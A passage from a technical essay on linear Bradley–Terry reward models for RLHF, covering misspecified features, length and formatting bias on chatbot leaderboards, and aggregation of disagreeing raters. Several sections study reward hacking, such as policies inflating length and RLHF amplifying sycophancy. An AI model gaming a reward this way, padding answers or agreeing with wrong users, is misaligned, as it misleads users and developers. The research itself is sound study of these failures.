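The selected directions beat random ones by 1.4 to 2.9 points and nearly matched the full hidden state. The random directions also did well, as random vectors often did in Luo and colleagues' experiments. So a direction can support accurate predictions without corresponding to anything people value.

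Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions generalise better than the full hidden state. When they used each reward model to filter training data for a policy, the selected directions led to higher final scores: 79.9% against 78.7% on SafeRLHF, 60.4% against 59.5% on Red-Teaming, and 65.2% against 64.9% on TruthfulQA. The safety test sets had only 1,000 pairs each, so differences of about one point could be due to chance.

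## Curved, interacting and missing features

Maximum likelihood returns a weight vector even if the rater's true reward isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features. The weights then depend on which pairs the developers collected as well as on what the rater wants. This can happen with a single rater whose choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

### A reward with a peak

Suppose the rater's ideal answer is 200 words long, and the true reward is

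r = −((length − 200)/100)².

Going from 100 to 200 words raises the reward from −1 to 0, while going from 300 to 400 words lowers it from −1 to −4. Both steps add 100 words, so if length is the only feature, the two pairs have the same feature difference and every linear reward gives them the same change in reward.

For answers of a and b hundred words, the true reward gap is

(b − 2)² − (a − 2)² = (a − b)(4 − a − b).

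The last factor is the slope of the reward halfway between the two lengths. A linear fit roughly averages these slopes over the pairs in the data.

Suppose the data contain only two kinds of pair, 100 words against 200 and 300 words against 400. The rater prefers the longer answer 73% of the time in the first kind and 5% in the second. Since the answers in every pair differ by a hundred words, the best-fitting weight w per hundred words makes σ(w) equal the overall share of choices for the longer answer.

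| Share of pairs with 100 against 200 words | Choices for the longer answer | Fitted weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 39% | −0.45 |
| 0% | 5% | −3.00 |

The weight changes sign when about 66% of the pairs are short. The rater has the same preferences in every row, and collecting more pairs in the same proportions would only make the estimate of the same weight more precise.

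*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the size of such an error as the largest difference between the true reward and the closest function the learner can represent. For lengths from 100 to 400 words, the closest straight line misses the rater's curve by up to 1.125, while the closest line for 100 to 200 words misses by at most 0.125. A linear weight on length can therefore work well for answers of similar length and fail once a policy writes much longer ones.

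Trained reward models show a curved relationship between reward and response length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Anthropic's data and plotted the rewards against response length. The reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly.

### When one feature changes the value of another

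A confident tone might add 1 to the reward of a correct answer and subtract 2 from the reward of a wrong one. If two answers are both correct and one is more confident, their difference in correctness and confidence is (0, 1), and the rater tends to prefer the more confident answer. If both are wrong, the difference is still (0, 1), but the rater tends to prefer the less confident answer. Correctness cancels out of both difference vectors, even though the rater's preference depends on it.

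The prompt can have the same effect. Suppose an extra joke is worth 1 in a birthday speech and −2 in a letter of condolence. If 90% of the pairs that differ by a joke are speeches and the rest are letters, the fitted weight on jokes is 0.71, so the reward model scores a letter of condolence higher if it contains a joke. If half the pairs are letters, the weight is −0.30, and the model scores a birthday speech lower if it contains a joke.

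Votes on LMArena may contain an example. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of chatbot responses. Users generally favoured positive tones, but very negative responses beat merely negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants the chatbot to be rude. They don't report separate win rates for such prompts, which would be an easy way to check.

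### Adding features or changing the weights

The simplest repair is to add features. With ℓ for length in hundreds of words, the peaked reward is

−(ℓ − 2)² = 4ℓ − ℓ² − 4,

which is linear in ℓ and ℓ² apart from the constant. The step from 100 to 200 words now has the feature difference (1, 3), and the step from 300 to 400 has (1, 7). The weights (4, −1) give gaps of 1 and −3, as they should. Interactions need products of features. For the jokes, the developer can add a feature that equals the number of jokes in letters of condolence and zero elsewhere. Its weight is −3, and the ordinary joke count keeps its weight of 1.

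The number of squares and products grows from three for two features to about 8.4 million for 4,096. Since the squared error for fixed features grows in proportion to their number, adding all the products would require about 2,000 times as many pairs to guarantee the same error. The increase is much smaller if few of the features matter. With 50 nonzero weights both before and after the products are added, the rate that Yao and colleagues derived for sparse rewards requires 2.7 times as many pairs. A nonlinear head can learn curves and interactions without a list of products, but its loss is no longer convex, and published comparisons give conflicting results on whether it improves accuracy.

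The reward model ArmoRM changes the weights with the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model and froze its backbone. They used ordinary linear regression to predict 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from the hidden state. They trained this step on scores for individual responses, which also show how much better one response is than another.

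A small network called a gate then reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and produces 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the 19 predicted ratings. The researchers trained the gate on preference pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss. Before that, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other ratings, because most of them were strongly correlated with verbosity. They chose each multiple so that the correlation disappeared on a reference dataset.

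For any one prompt, the ArmoRM reward is still linear in the backbone's features, so each preference pair still reduces to a difference vector. The weights that multiply this vector depend on the prompt and are limited to combinations of 19 directions. This keeps the linear part small, although the gate has over 6 million parameters. Because the gate's weights can't be negative, it could give a humour rating zero weight for a letter of condolence but couldn't make humour lower the reward.

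ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its backbone. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult chat pairs and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. The gate may explain only part of the improvement, since ArmoRM also learned from the ratings and corrected for verbosity. Fitting 19 fixed weights to the same preference pairs would have shown how much the prompt-dependent weights added.

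### What a missing feature does to the weights

Now suppose the reward is linear, but the features leave out a quality that matters. Let z be the difference in recorded features between two responses, taken in an order fixed before anyone judges them. Let q be the difference in the missing quality, and let v be that quality's weight. The true reward gap is w·z + vq.

With unlimited data, the fitted weights ŵ make the average of

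( σ(w·z + vq) − σ(ŵ·z) ) z

equal to zero. For small gaps σ(t) ≈ ½ + t/4, so the average of (w·z + vq − ŵ·z) z is approximately zero too. Solving for ŵ gives

ŵ ≈ w + v Σ⁻¹ E[qz],

where Σ is the difference covariance and E is the average over pairs. The last term is the omitted-feature bias. It contains Σ⁻¹E[qz], which is the weight vector we would get by using least squares to predict the missing quality from the recorded features.

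For example, suppose the rater values each correct fact at 0.8 and doesn't care about length, but length is the reward model's only feature. In every pair, one answer is a hundred words longer. The longer answer has one more correct fact in three quarters of the pairs and one fewer in the rest. E[qz] is then ¾ − ¼ = ½, so the formula gives length a weight of 0.8 × ½ = 0.4 per hundred words. The rater prefers the longer answer 59.5% of the time, so the exact weight is 0.38.

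Testing on held-out pairs from the same source wouldn't reveal a problem, because length helps predict the choices in them. The weight on length becomes harmful when a policy learns to add words without adding facts.

A missing quality affects the fit even when it is unrelated to the recorded features. Suppose a recorded feature has a true weight of 1, and a missing quality adds 2 to the reward gap or subtracts 2 from it with equal probability. For a pair that differs by one unit of the recorded feature, the average probability of preferring the response with more of that feature is (σ(3) + σ(−1))/2 = 0.61, so the fitted weight is only 0.45. The small-gap formula does not include this shrinkage because it approximates the logistic curve with a straight line.

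### Length and formatting on chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry strength for each one. Its operator, LMSYS, added style features to that regression in *Does style matter?* (2024). Each feature compares the two responses in a vote by their length or how often they use lists, headings or bold text. The last row of the table comes from the 2025 analysis by Chen and colleagues, which also controlled for tone and emojis.

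| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Length, formatting, tone and emojis (2025) | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

Length had by far the largest weight. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual for normalised features, an extra unit of length raises the longer response's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to 56%. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

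The weight on lists is an actual example of omitted-feature bias. It falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the regression. By the bias formula, the difference of 0.080 means that responses with one more unit of lists were about 0.32 units longer, given the same headings and bold text. Most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer responses, or for something else that came with length.

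The weight on length may have the same problem. The regression gives each chatbot a single strength, which accounts for the average quality of its answers, but a chatbot's longer answers may also be its better ones. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and more accurate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) makes a similar adjustment to an automated benchmark and treats length as an undesirable mediator, a way for a chatbot to influence the judge without giving better answers. But some answers are longer because they contain more of what the user needs, and the adjustment removes the credit for that too.

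Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard with a strong length effect. Responses won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer than the competing response, and 20% when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load, though probably not because of the wait itself. Scale AI suggests that users take a delay as a sign of careful thought, or that the regression omits some quality that slower responses have.

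LMSYS also had to account for curvature, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one. It measured length by (A − B)/(A + B), where A and B are the token counts. This gives 0.33 for 40 tokens against 20 but 0.02 for 520 against 500. The measure is fine for a leaderboard, but it can't be written as one response's score minus the other's. If it could, the values for 400 against 200 and 200 against 100, each 0.33, would add up to 0.67 for 400 against 100, but the formula gives 0.6. A reward model could use the logarithm of length, which also makes equal proportional changes count equally and gives each response its own score.

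### Training pairs that isolate a cause

Researchers call a reward model causally confused when it relies on a feature that accompanies good responses but doesn't make them better. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) states the goal as a reward that stays the same when only the length or style of a response changes. Ordinary preference pairs rarely enforce this, because their responses differ in many ways at once.

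Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) create pairs for this purpose in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to identify which attributes make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, and the better version counts as preferred. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.

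Suppose a reward has two features, the number of correct facts relevant to the question and the length of the response. A pair of responses with the difference (2, 1) under its own question has the difference (0, 1) under an unrelated question, because none of the facts are relevant to it. Labelling the pair a tie under the unrelated question pushes the weight on length towards zero. This only works if the features combine the prompt with the response. If they described the response alone, the difference vector would be the same under both questions, and the preference and tie labels would contradict each other.

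On RewardBench, a Bradley–Terry reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored 79.1% with ordinary training, 83.5% with RRM (an earlier data-augmentation method) and 85.5% with Crome. Accuracy on safety pairs rose from 69.3% to 84.1%. On difficult chat pairs, Crome scored 65.8%, below RRM's 69.2%.

Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of N responses and had GPT-4 compare the picks. GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 28% of comparisons and the ordinary reward model's in 14% for N = 4, and in 45% and 22% for N = 32, with the rest ties. They present the growing gap as evidence that Crome is robust to rare flaws that appear only in large samples. But in both cases Crome won 67% of the comparisons that weren't ties, so the gap grew because there were fewer ties.

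Srivastava and colleagues support the method with a theorem about rewards that include products of attributes. They treat each product as an extra feature and fit a sparse linear regression to differences between original and rewritten answers. The error grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant attributes. The theorem assumes that changing a relevant attribute never changes an irrelevant one. Real rewrites often violate this assumption. For example, adding a missing step to a proof also makes it longer. They designed the tied pairs partly to handle such cases.

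Another option is to ask raters for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains reward models for robot behaviour on comparisons paired with short explanations. It uses each explanation as a direction in feature space to identify which part of the difference mattered to the rater. The paper reports much less causal confusion than with earlier methods.

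*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses sparsity instead. The reward is a weighted sum of non-negative factors, and training pushes most of the factors and weights close to zero. That should remove many weak coincidental correlations, but it protects less against length, which often predicts choices well enough to keep its weight.

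### What optimisation does to a wrong weight

A linear reward has the same slope everywhere. If a feature has a positive weight and a policy can change it freely, more of the feature always raises the reward, so the best policy increases it as far as the constraints allow. The usual constraint in RLHF is the penalty for moving away from the original model.

The effect is easy to calculate if the features of the original model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance S. Multiplying that distribution by e^(w·φ/η), where η is the strength of the penalty, and rescaling it gives another normal distribution with the same covariance and the mean

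μ + Sw/η.

Halving the penalty doubles the shift, and nothing in the fitted reward ever stops it.

Take the rater whose ideal length is 200 words, and the weight of 0.68 from the data with 90% short pairs. Suppose the original model's answers average 150 words with a standard deviation of 50.

| Penalty η | Average length | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 150 words | 1.02 | −0.50 |
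| 0.34 | 200 words | 1.36 | −0.25 |
| 0.10 | 320 words | 2.18 | −1.69 |
| 0.05 | 490 words | 3.33 | −8.66 |

At first the true reward improves, because the original answers were too short. It then falls, but a developer who watched only the fitted reward would miss this, because the fitted reward keeps rising.

The shift Sw/η also changes zero-weight features that are correlated with a rewarded feature in the original model's responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a version of this result that doesn't assume a normal distribution, and applies it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Optimisation makes a behaviour more common if it is overrepresented among the original model's high-reward responses. The size of the change depends on how much the original model's responses vary, so a model that almost never agrees with a false claim has little sycophancy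 to amplify. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) splits the learned reward into true quality and a spurious part, and shows that the spurious part can dominate the choice of responses when the penalty is weak.

In experiments from *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), increasing the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's scores but improved the policy's win rate. Capping the reward had a similar effect. A cap removes the incentive to push a feature further once the reward reaches the limit, though it doesn't correct a wrong weight.

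OpenAI's *where the goblins came from* describes an unintended reward of this kind in the company's own training. One reward signal favoured responses that mentioned creatures, and OpenAI's models began to bring up goblins and gremlins in unrelated conversations. The company removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned creatures even more often than its predecessor.

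Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of length bias on a policy and tested a remedy, FiMi-RM. They trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone, so that it learned the curve. They then trained the reward model further, with an extra loss term that penalises correlation with this prediction. They compared FiMi-RM with an ordinary reward model and two methods that assume a linear length effect: a fixed penalty per token, and ODIN, which uses separate heads for length and quality. To test the effect on a policy, they used reward models to relabel 8,000 preference pairs, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the new labels with DPO. The win rates are against the model before DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge.

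| Reward model | Accuracy when the preferred answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Tokens per answer after DPO | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 61.7% | 58.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 62.9% | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 63.2% | 58.9% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 67.3% | 62.2% |

With FiMi-RM, the policy's answers were almost a third shorter than with the ordinary reward model and won more often. The rise in the unadjusted win rate is the more convincing result, since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. It is less clear that fitting a curve caused the improvement, because FiMi-RM also discouraged length much more strongly than the two linear methods, as the accuracy columns show. Replacing its small network with a straight line and keeping everything else the same would separate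 the two explanations. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that people may want longer answers for good reasons, and sometimes ask for them.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers suppress a single bias, optimisation moves to other features correlated with it. The Arena regression has the same pattern, since the weight on lists more than triples when length is left out. The paper also cites a 2025 study of two standard length corrections, one that balances the data and one that uses separate heads. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

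### How much language-model features help

A direction in a language model's hidden state may already measure whether an answer is too long for the question, or whether a joke suits the occasion. Because the backbone processes the prompt and response together, it can compute products of prompt features and response features. A reward that is linear in the hidden-state features can therefore be strongly curved in length, and assuming this kind of linearity is a much weaker assumption than assuming that reward is linear in word count.

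Rich features can also give a linear reward a sensible maximum, provided that the fitted weights are right. The peaked reward 4ℓ − ℓ² is linear in ℓ and ℓ². Because a text's length determines its squared length, the possible feature vectors lie on a parabola, and the reward on that parabola is highest at ℓ = 2, or 200 words. If a policy could vary the two features independently, the reward would have no maximum.

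The evidence is mixed. Zhao and colleagues observed the flattening in ordinary reward models, so training can produce features that encode such a curve. With frozen features, Movva and colleagues' linear model performed nearly as well as a fine-tuned model on LMArena votes, but not on Anthropic's data.

Another test is whether adding simple features to a language model improves its predictions. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added response length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt to ten language models, along with interactions between these features and the text features. On Anthropic's data, the AUC rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. This gain suggests that the text features did not already contain all of this information in a usable form. However, the fine-tuned reward model in Movva and colleagues' tests reached 0.789 on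 the same dataset without extra features. If the two AUCs are comparable, Oprea and Bâra's text-only models were weak baselines, and better training might have achieved part of the gain.

A developer with frozen features can test linearity more directly by fitting separate weights to two domains, such as coding and general chat, and comparing the reward gaps they predict for the same held-out pairs. Fitting weights to two random halves of one domain gives a baseline for disagreement due to noise. If the domains disagree much more than the halves do, a single weight vector misses a dependence on the prompt. Without that baseline, a disagreement such as the one between Li and colleagues' two caption-trained heads could be due to noise or misspecification.

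A second test is to compare linear and nonlinear heads on the same stored embeddings. The comparison should use the likelihood of held-out choices, since accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the reward gaps.

The peaked reward suggests a third test, which needs no new model. Developers can take pairs with the same difference in length and group them by average length. If the reward is linear in length and the other features are comparable across the groups, the longer answer should win as often in short pairs as in long ones. When the features come from a frozen hidden state, developers can check whether the linear model's errors depend on the midpoint of the two feature vectors, since only the difference matters under the linear assumption.

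None of these tests can detect a quality that the features leave out entirely. To find one, developers have to change one thing at a time and collect new judgments. They could pad some answers with harmless but useless sentences and ask raters to compare them with the originals. If the reward model scores the padded answers higher but raters prefer the originals or have no preference, the model's weight on length came from something else that longer answers had in the training data.

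## One weight vector for many people

A reward model with curved or incomplete features can be wrong even with a single rater. Real datasets also pool choices from many people with different weight vectors, so the pooled choices may not follow any linear Bradley–Terry model, even if each person's choices follow one exactly.

### A cycle from three consistent raters

Suppose a prompt has three responses, each described by two features. Their feature vectors have length 1 and point at 0° for A, 120° for B and 240° for C. Three raters compare the responses. The raters' weight vectors have length 3 and point at 30°, 150° and 270°. A rater's reward for a response is then 3 times the cosine of the angle between the rater's weight vector and the response's feature vector.

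| Direction of the rater's weights | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2.6 | 0 | −2.6 |
| 150° | −2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 270° | 0 | −2.6 | 2.6 |

When these raters compare A with B, their reward gaps are 2.6, −5.2 and 2.6, so they choose A with probabilities of 93%, 0.6% and 93%. If we don't know which rater is answering, the probability that A wins is the average, 62%. By symmetry, B beats C and C beats A with the same probability. The pooled preferences form a cycle, although every rater has a consistent ranking. Unlike Tversky's cycles, which came from the way one person compared features, this one comes entirely from pooling. It is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described the same problem in voting.

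A log-odds of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 62%. For any scalar reward, the three log-odds around the cycle must sum to 0, but here they sum to 1.5.

If the data contain the three pairs equally often, the best single weight vector is zero. At w = 0, the gradient of the loss is proportional to

(A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0.

The loss is convex and the differences span the plane, so the minimum is unique. The fitted reward model gives every response the same score, so it predicts choices no better than a coin flip. Someone could predict 95% of the choices from each rater's weights, or 62% from the pooled probabilities alone.

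The cycle depends on how the triangle of responses is oriented relative to the raters' weight vectors. If we rotate the triangle by 30° and keep the weight vectors fixed, every pooled preference becomes exactly 50%.

### Why averaging breaks the model

With m raters, the pooled probability for a feature difference z is

(1/m) Σ σ(w_h·z),

where w_h is the weight vector of rater h. A reward model with the average weight vector w̄ predicts σ(w̄·z) instead. The two generally differ because σ is curved. In the triangle example w̄ is zero, so this model would predict 50% for every pair.

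When reward gaps are small, σ(t) ≈ ½ + t/4, so the pooled probability is close to ½ + w̄·z/4 and a single weight vector works well. If the raters' weights had length 0.3 instead of 3, each response would beat the next only 50.07% of the time. As the weights grow, this rate approaches two thirds. A single weight vector therefore works worst when people hold strong, opposing preferences.

Pooling raters who disagree can also violate the linear model without producing a cycle. Suppose length is the only feature, and each additional hundred words raises the reward by 3 for half of the raters and lowers it by 1 for the other half. The longer answer wins 61% of the time when it is a hundred words longer, but only 56% when it is two hundred words longer. The raters who like length were already almost certain to choose the longer answer, while the others become more certain to reject it. Under a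 linear reward, doubling the difference in length would double the log-odds, but here it reduces them by about half.

In anonymous data, people who firmly disagree with each other can produce the same choice probabilities as people who each waver between the options. Developers can tell the two apart only if they can link several choices to the same person.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

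Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied this problem as one of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. They showed that fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to such data amounts to using the Borda count, according to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024). This voting rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it and adds up the points.

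The result holds when the reward of each response can be any number, and it follows from setting the gradient to zero. If people compare all pairs equally often, then at the minimum every response y satisfies

Σ σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) = Σ P(y preferred to y′),

where both sums run over the rivals y′ and P is the pooled probability. The right-hand side is the average number of rivals that y beats, which is its Borda score. If one response has a higher reward than another, its sum on the left is larger, so its Borda score is higher too.

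A majority's favourite can lose under this rule. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The average scores are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, so the fitted reward is highest for B, although 60% of raters prefer A. If we remove C from the comparisons, A comes first. The order of A and B therefore depends on which other responses the developers included.

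The fitted order can also differ from the order of average rewards. Suppose a user asks for a snack recipe, and for 90% of raters, a recipe with peanuts has a reward 3 higher than one without. The other 10% are allergic, and for them its reward is 50 lower. The peanut recipe wins 86% of comparisons, so it gets the higher fitted reward, but its average reward is 2.3 lower. Once a rater is nearly certain to reject a response, a stronger objection hardly changes the data.

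### Linear social choice

The Borda result assumes that every response can have its own reward, whereas a linear reward model scores all responses with the same few weights. Ge and colleagues use the term "linear social choice" for the problem of combining people's preferences under this restriction. They assume that each rater has a weight vector and ranks all the responses by the resulting rewards, without errors. An aggregation rule then produces a single weight vector, which determines the group's ranking.

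Ge and colleagues test rules for combining many raters' preferences into one linear reward against two conditions from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the group's ranking does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some linear reward agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule outputs that reward's ranking. They prove that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any other loss in a broad class of convex functions, can violate both conditions.

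A single linear reward fitted to several raters' choices can go against every rater's preferences. In a small example of our own, two raters have weights (1, 2) on length and correct facts, and a third has weights (−1, 0). We fit a linear reward to their choices between responses A, B and C, then use it to score a new response, D.

| Response | Length (hundreds of words) | Correct facts | Reward for each of the two raters | Reward for the third rater | Fitted reward |
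|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 6 | −4 | 1.87 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 5 | −3 | 1.40 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.94 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.47 |

Two thirds of the choices favour A over B, A over C, and B over C. The loss is lowest when the rewards of A, B and C are evenly spaced, and length alone spaces them evenly. The fitted weights are therefore (0.47, 0). Correct facts get no weight, although two raters value them twice as much as a hundred words and the third doesn't mind them. All three raters prefer D to C, but the reward model scores C higher.

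In this example nobody had compared D with anything. Ge and colleagues prove that the violation can persist even when the data contain every rater's complete ranking. They start with three responses arranged like A, B and C and add a slightly altered copy of each. Every rater prefers the copy of the third response to the original. If the alterations are small enough, the extra comparisons barely change the fit, which still ranks the original above its copy.

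*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how a fitted linear reward model can misorder two options that all raters rank the same way. When raters disagree about other pairs, the loss penalises a large reward gap in either direction, which limits the size of the weights. The fit then depends most on common comparisons and on those with long difference vectors. A unanimous preference between options with similar features can have too little influence to determine their order.

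Large groups of human raters rarely agree unanimously, so it is unclear how often this matters for them. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore apply the model to training with a short list of written principles, treating each principle as a voter. A violation then occurs when a response that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another gets a lower reward.

### Changing the rule, the data or the loss

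Ge and colleagues first tried counting only the majority's choice on each pair. This satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but they proved that no linear rule based on majorities alone can guarantee Pareto optimality. They then constructed a rule that satisfies both conditions. It ranks responses by how many others each one beats in a majority vote, but the ranking must be one that some weight vector can produce, and it must respect every unanimous preference. The rule's only inputs are which pairs raters agree on unanimously and which response the majority prefers in each pair, so developers could estimate them from a sample. But the rule assumes that every rater's ranking is exactly linear in the features.

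A more flexible reward doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both conditions can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, given suitable limits on their parameters. The polynomial counterexamples need more responses as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. Pareto optimality holds when every response can have its own reward, as in the Borda result, but a reward model has to score too many responses to set each reward independently.

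Hollender and Kraiczy then keep the linear reward and the usual loss but assume that the feature differences in the data all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. Pareto optimality holds under this assumption. By symmetry, each rater's loss depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to the rater's own weights, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. If the fitted reward contradicted a unanimous preference for some direction x, rotating the fitted weights towards x would reduce their angle to every rater's weights and lower every rater's loss, so the fit could not have been optimal.

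Pairwise majority consistency still fails under these conditions, but that may not matter much. If 51% of raters have one weight vector and 49% have another, pairwise majority consistency requires the group's ranking to match the larger camp's exactly, and to switch to the other camp's ranking if two percentage points of raters change sides.

Developers can give all difference vectors the same length by rescaling them in the loss. Covering every direction evenly is much harder, and in a space of 4,096 features it is probably impossible. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting the comparisons or collecting more where coverage is poor, but they don't say how much data this would take.

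Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, make no assumptions about the raters or the distribution of the pairs. They give each response its own correction ε, making its reward w·φ + ε. A linear program finds the smallest total correction for which the rewards agree with every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as the cycles among them allow. New responses have no correction, so their rewards depend only on the weights. A second version of the program therefore also penalises pairs that the weights alone rank incorrectly.

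The test used data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a question. It combined 500 questions and used 768 features from a frozen text encoder. The table shows how many of the group's preferences the weights reversed.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
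| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Linear program, smallest correction | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Linear program with the extra penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The improvement is large, but Nasipuri and colleagues measured it on the same preferences they used for fitting. Four statements per question give at most 3,000 pairs, which a model with 768 weights can overfit substantially. The linear program also optimises something close to the reported measure, while the Bradley–Terry loss is designed to predict how many people will choose each response. A test on new questions would show how much of the advantage remains.

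### Discarded information and irreconcilable disagreement

If one weight vector predicts pooled choices badly, the features may be too crude, or people may disagree in a way that no scalar reward can represent. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) separate these two sources of error exactly.

Let p be the true pooled probability for a pair of responses, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that have the same two feature vectors. The excess loss of a reward model is the amount by which its average loss exceeds that of someone who knows p. It equals

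E[ KL(p ‖ p̃) ] + E[ KL(p̃ ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))) ].

Here KL(p ‖ q) is the extra logistic loss from predicting the probability q when the true one is p. The first term is the information the features discard. The second is the error that remains in fitting p̃ with differences of a scalar reward. The split works because the reward depends only on the features, so it can't vary among pairs with the same features.

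The formula holds for any function of the features, not only a linear one. For a linear head, the second term also includes any error from forcing the reward to be a weighted sum.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with three responses that have the binary features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each response beats the next with probability 2/3, and the last beats the first with the same probability. If the reward model uses only the first feature, it can't distinguish the first and third responses. Averaging over pairs with the same features then gives p̃ = ½ for every pair, so the cycle disappears, and all the excess loss, 0.057 per pair, comes from discarded information. If the reward model uses both features, it can distinguish all three responses and discards no information. But the cycle remains, and the best the model can do is give all three the same reward. The excess loss is again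 0.057 per pair, and all of it comes from disagreement.

More detailed features never increase the first term, but they can increase the second by revealing cycles that coarser features average away. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the second term that grows with the number and strength of the cycles. They conclude that an intermediate number of features may be best.

However, if the richer features contain the coarser ones, a head can ignore the additional information and give the same rewards, so the total loss can't rise with unlimited data and an optimal head. In the three-response example, the total stays the same while loss moves from one term to the other. Dong and colleagues' theorem concerns a lower bound, which can rise even when the loss doesn't. The theorem also limits the size of the reward gaps in a way that changes with the features, which could make richer features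 worse. With limited data, richer features can also do worse because there are more weights to estimate, but that would happen even if everyone agreed.

The experiments used joke ratings from the Jester dataset, sushi rankings, and human judgments of chatbot dialogues from MT-Bench. Dong and colleagues turned each item into a vector with a frozen sentence encoder, grouped items at increasingly fine resolution, and fitted one reward per group. As the resolution increased, the loss from discarded information fell and the loss from disagreement rose. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate resolution.

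An exact fit to nested groups would not produce such a minimum, so incomplete optimisation may be the cause. In the version for DPO, the researchers left the language model unchanged and averaged its implicit rewards within each group. They did not adjust those rewards to the finer groups, so the total could rise.

These tests are also very different from ordinary reward-model training. Nobody trained a language model on the preferences, and the fitted rewards didn't have to be linear in the features. The experiments support the idea that finer descriptions expose more disagreement, but they don't show that a developer should use a smaller backbone.

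Developers can test directly for irreconcilable disagreement. They can collect many labels for each pair among three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C, and then add the estimated log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the sum differs from zero by more than sampling error, no scalar reward fits the pool, whatever features it uses.

### Personal weights over shared features

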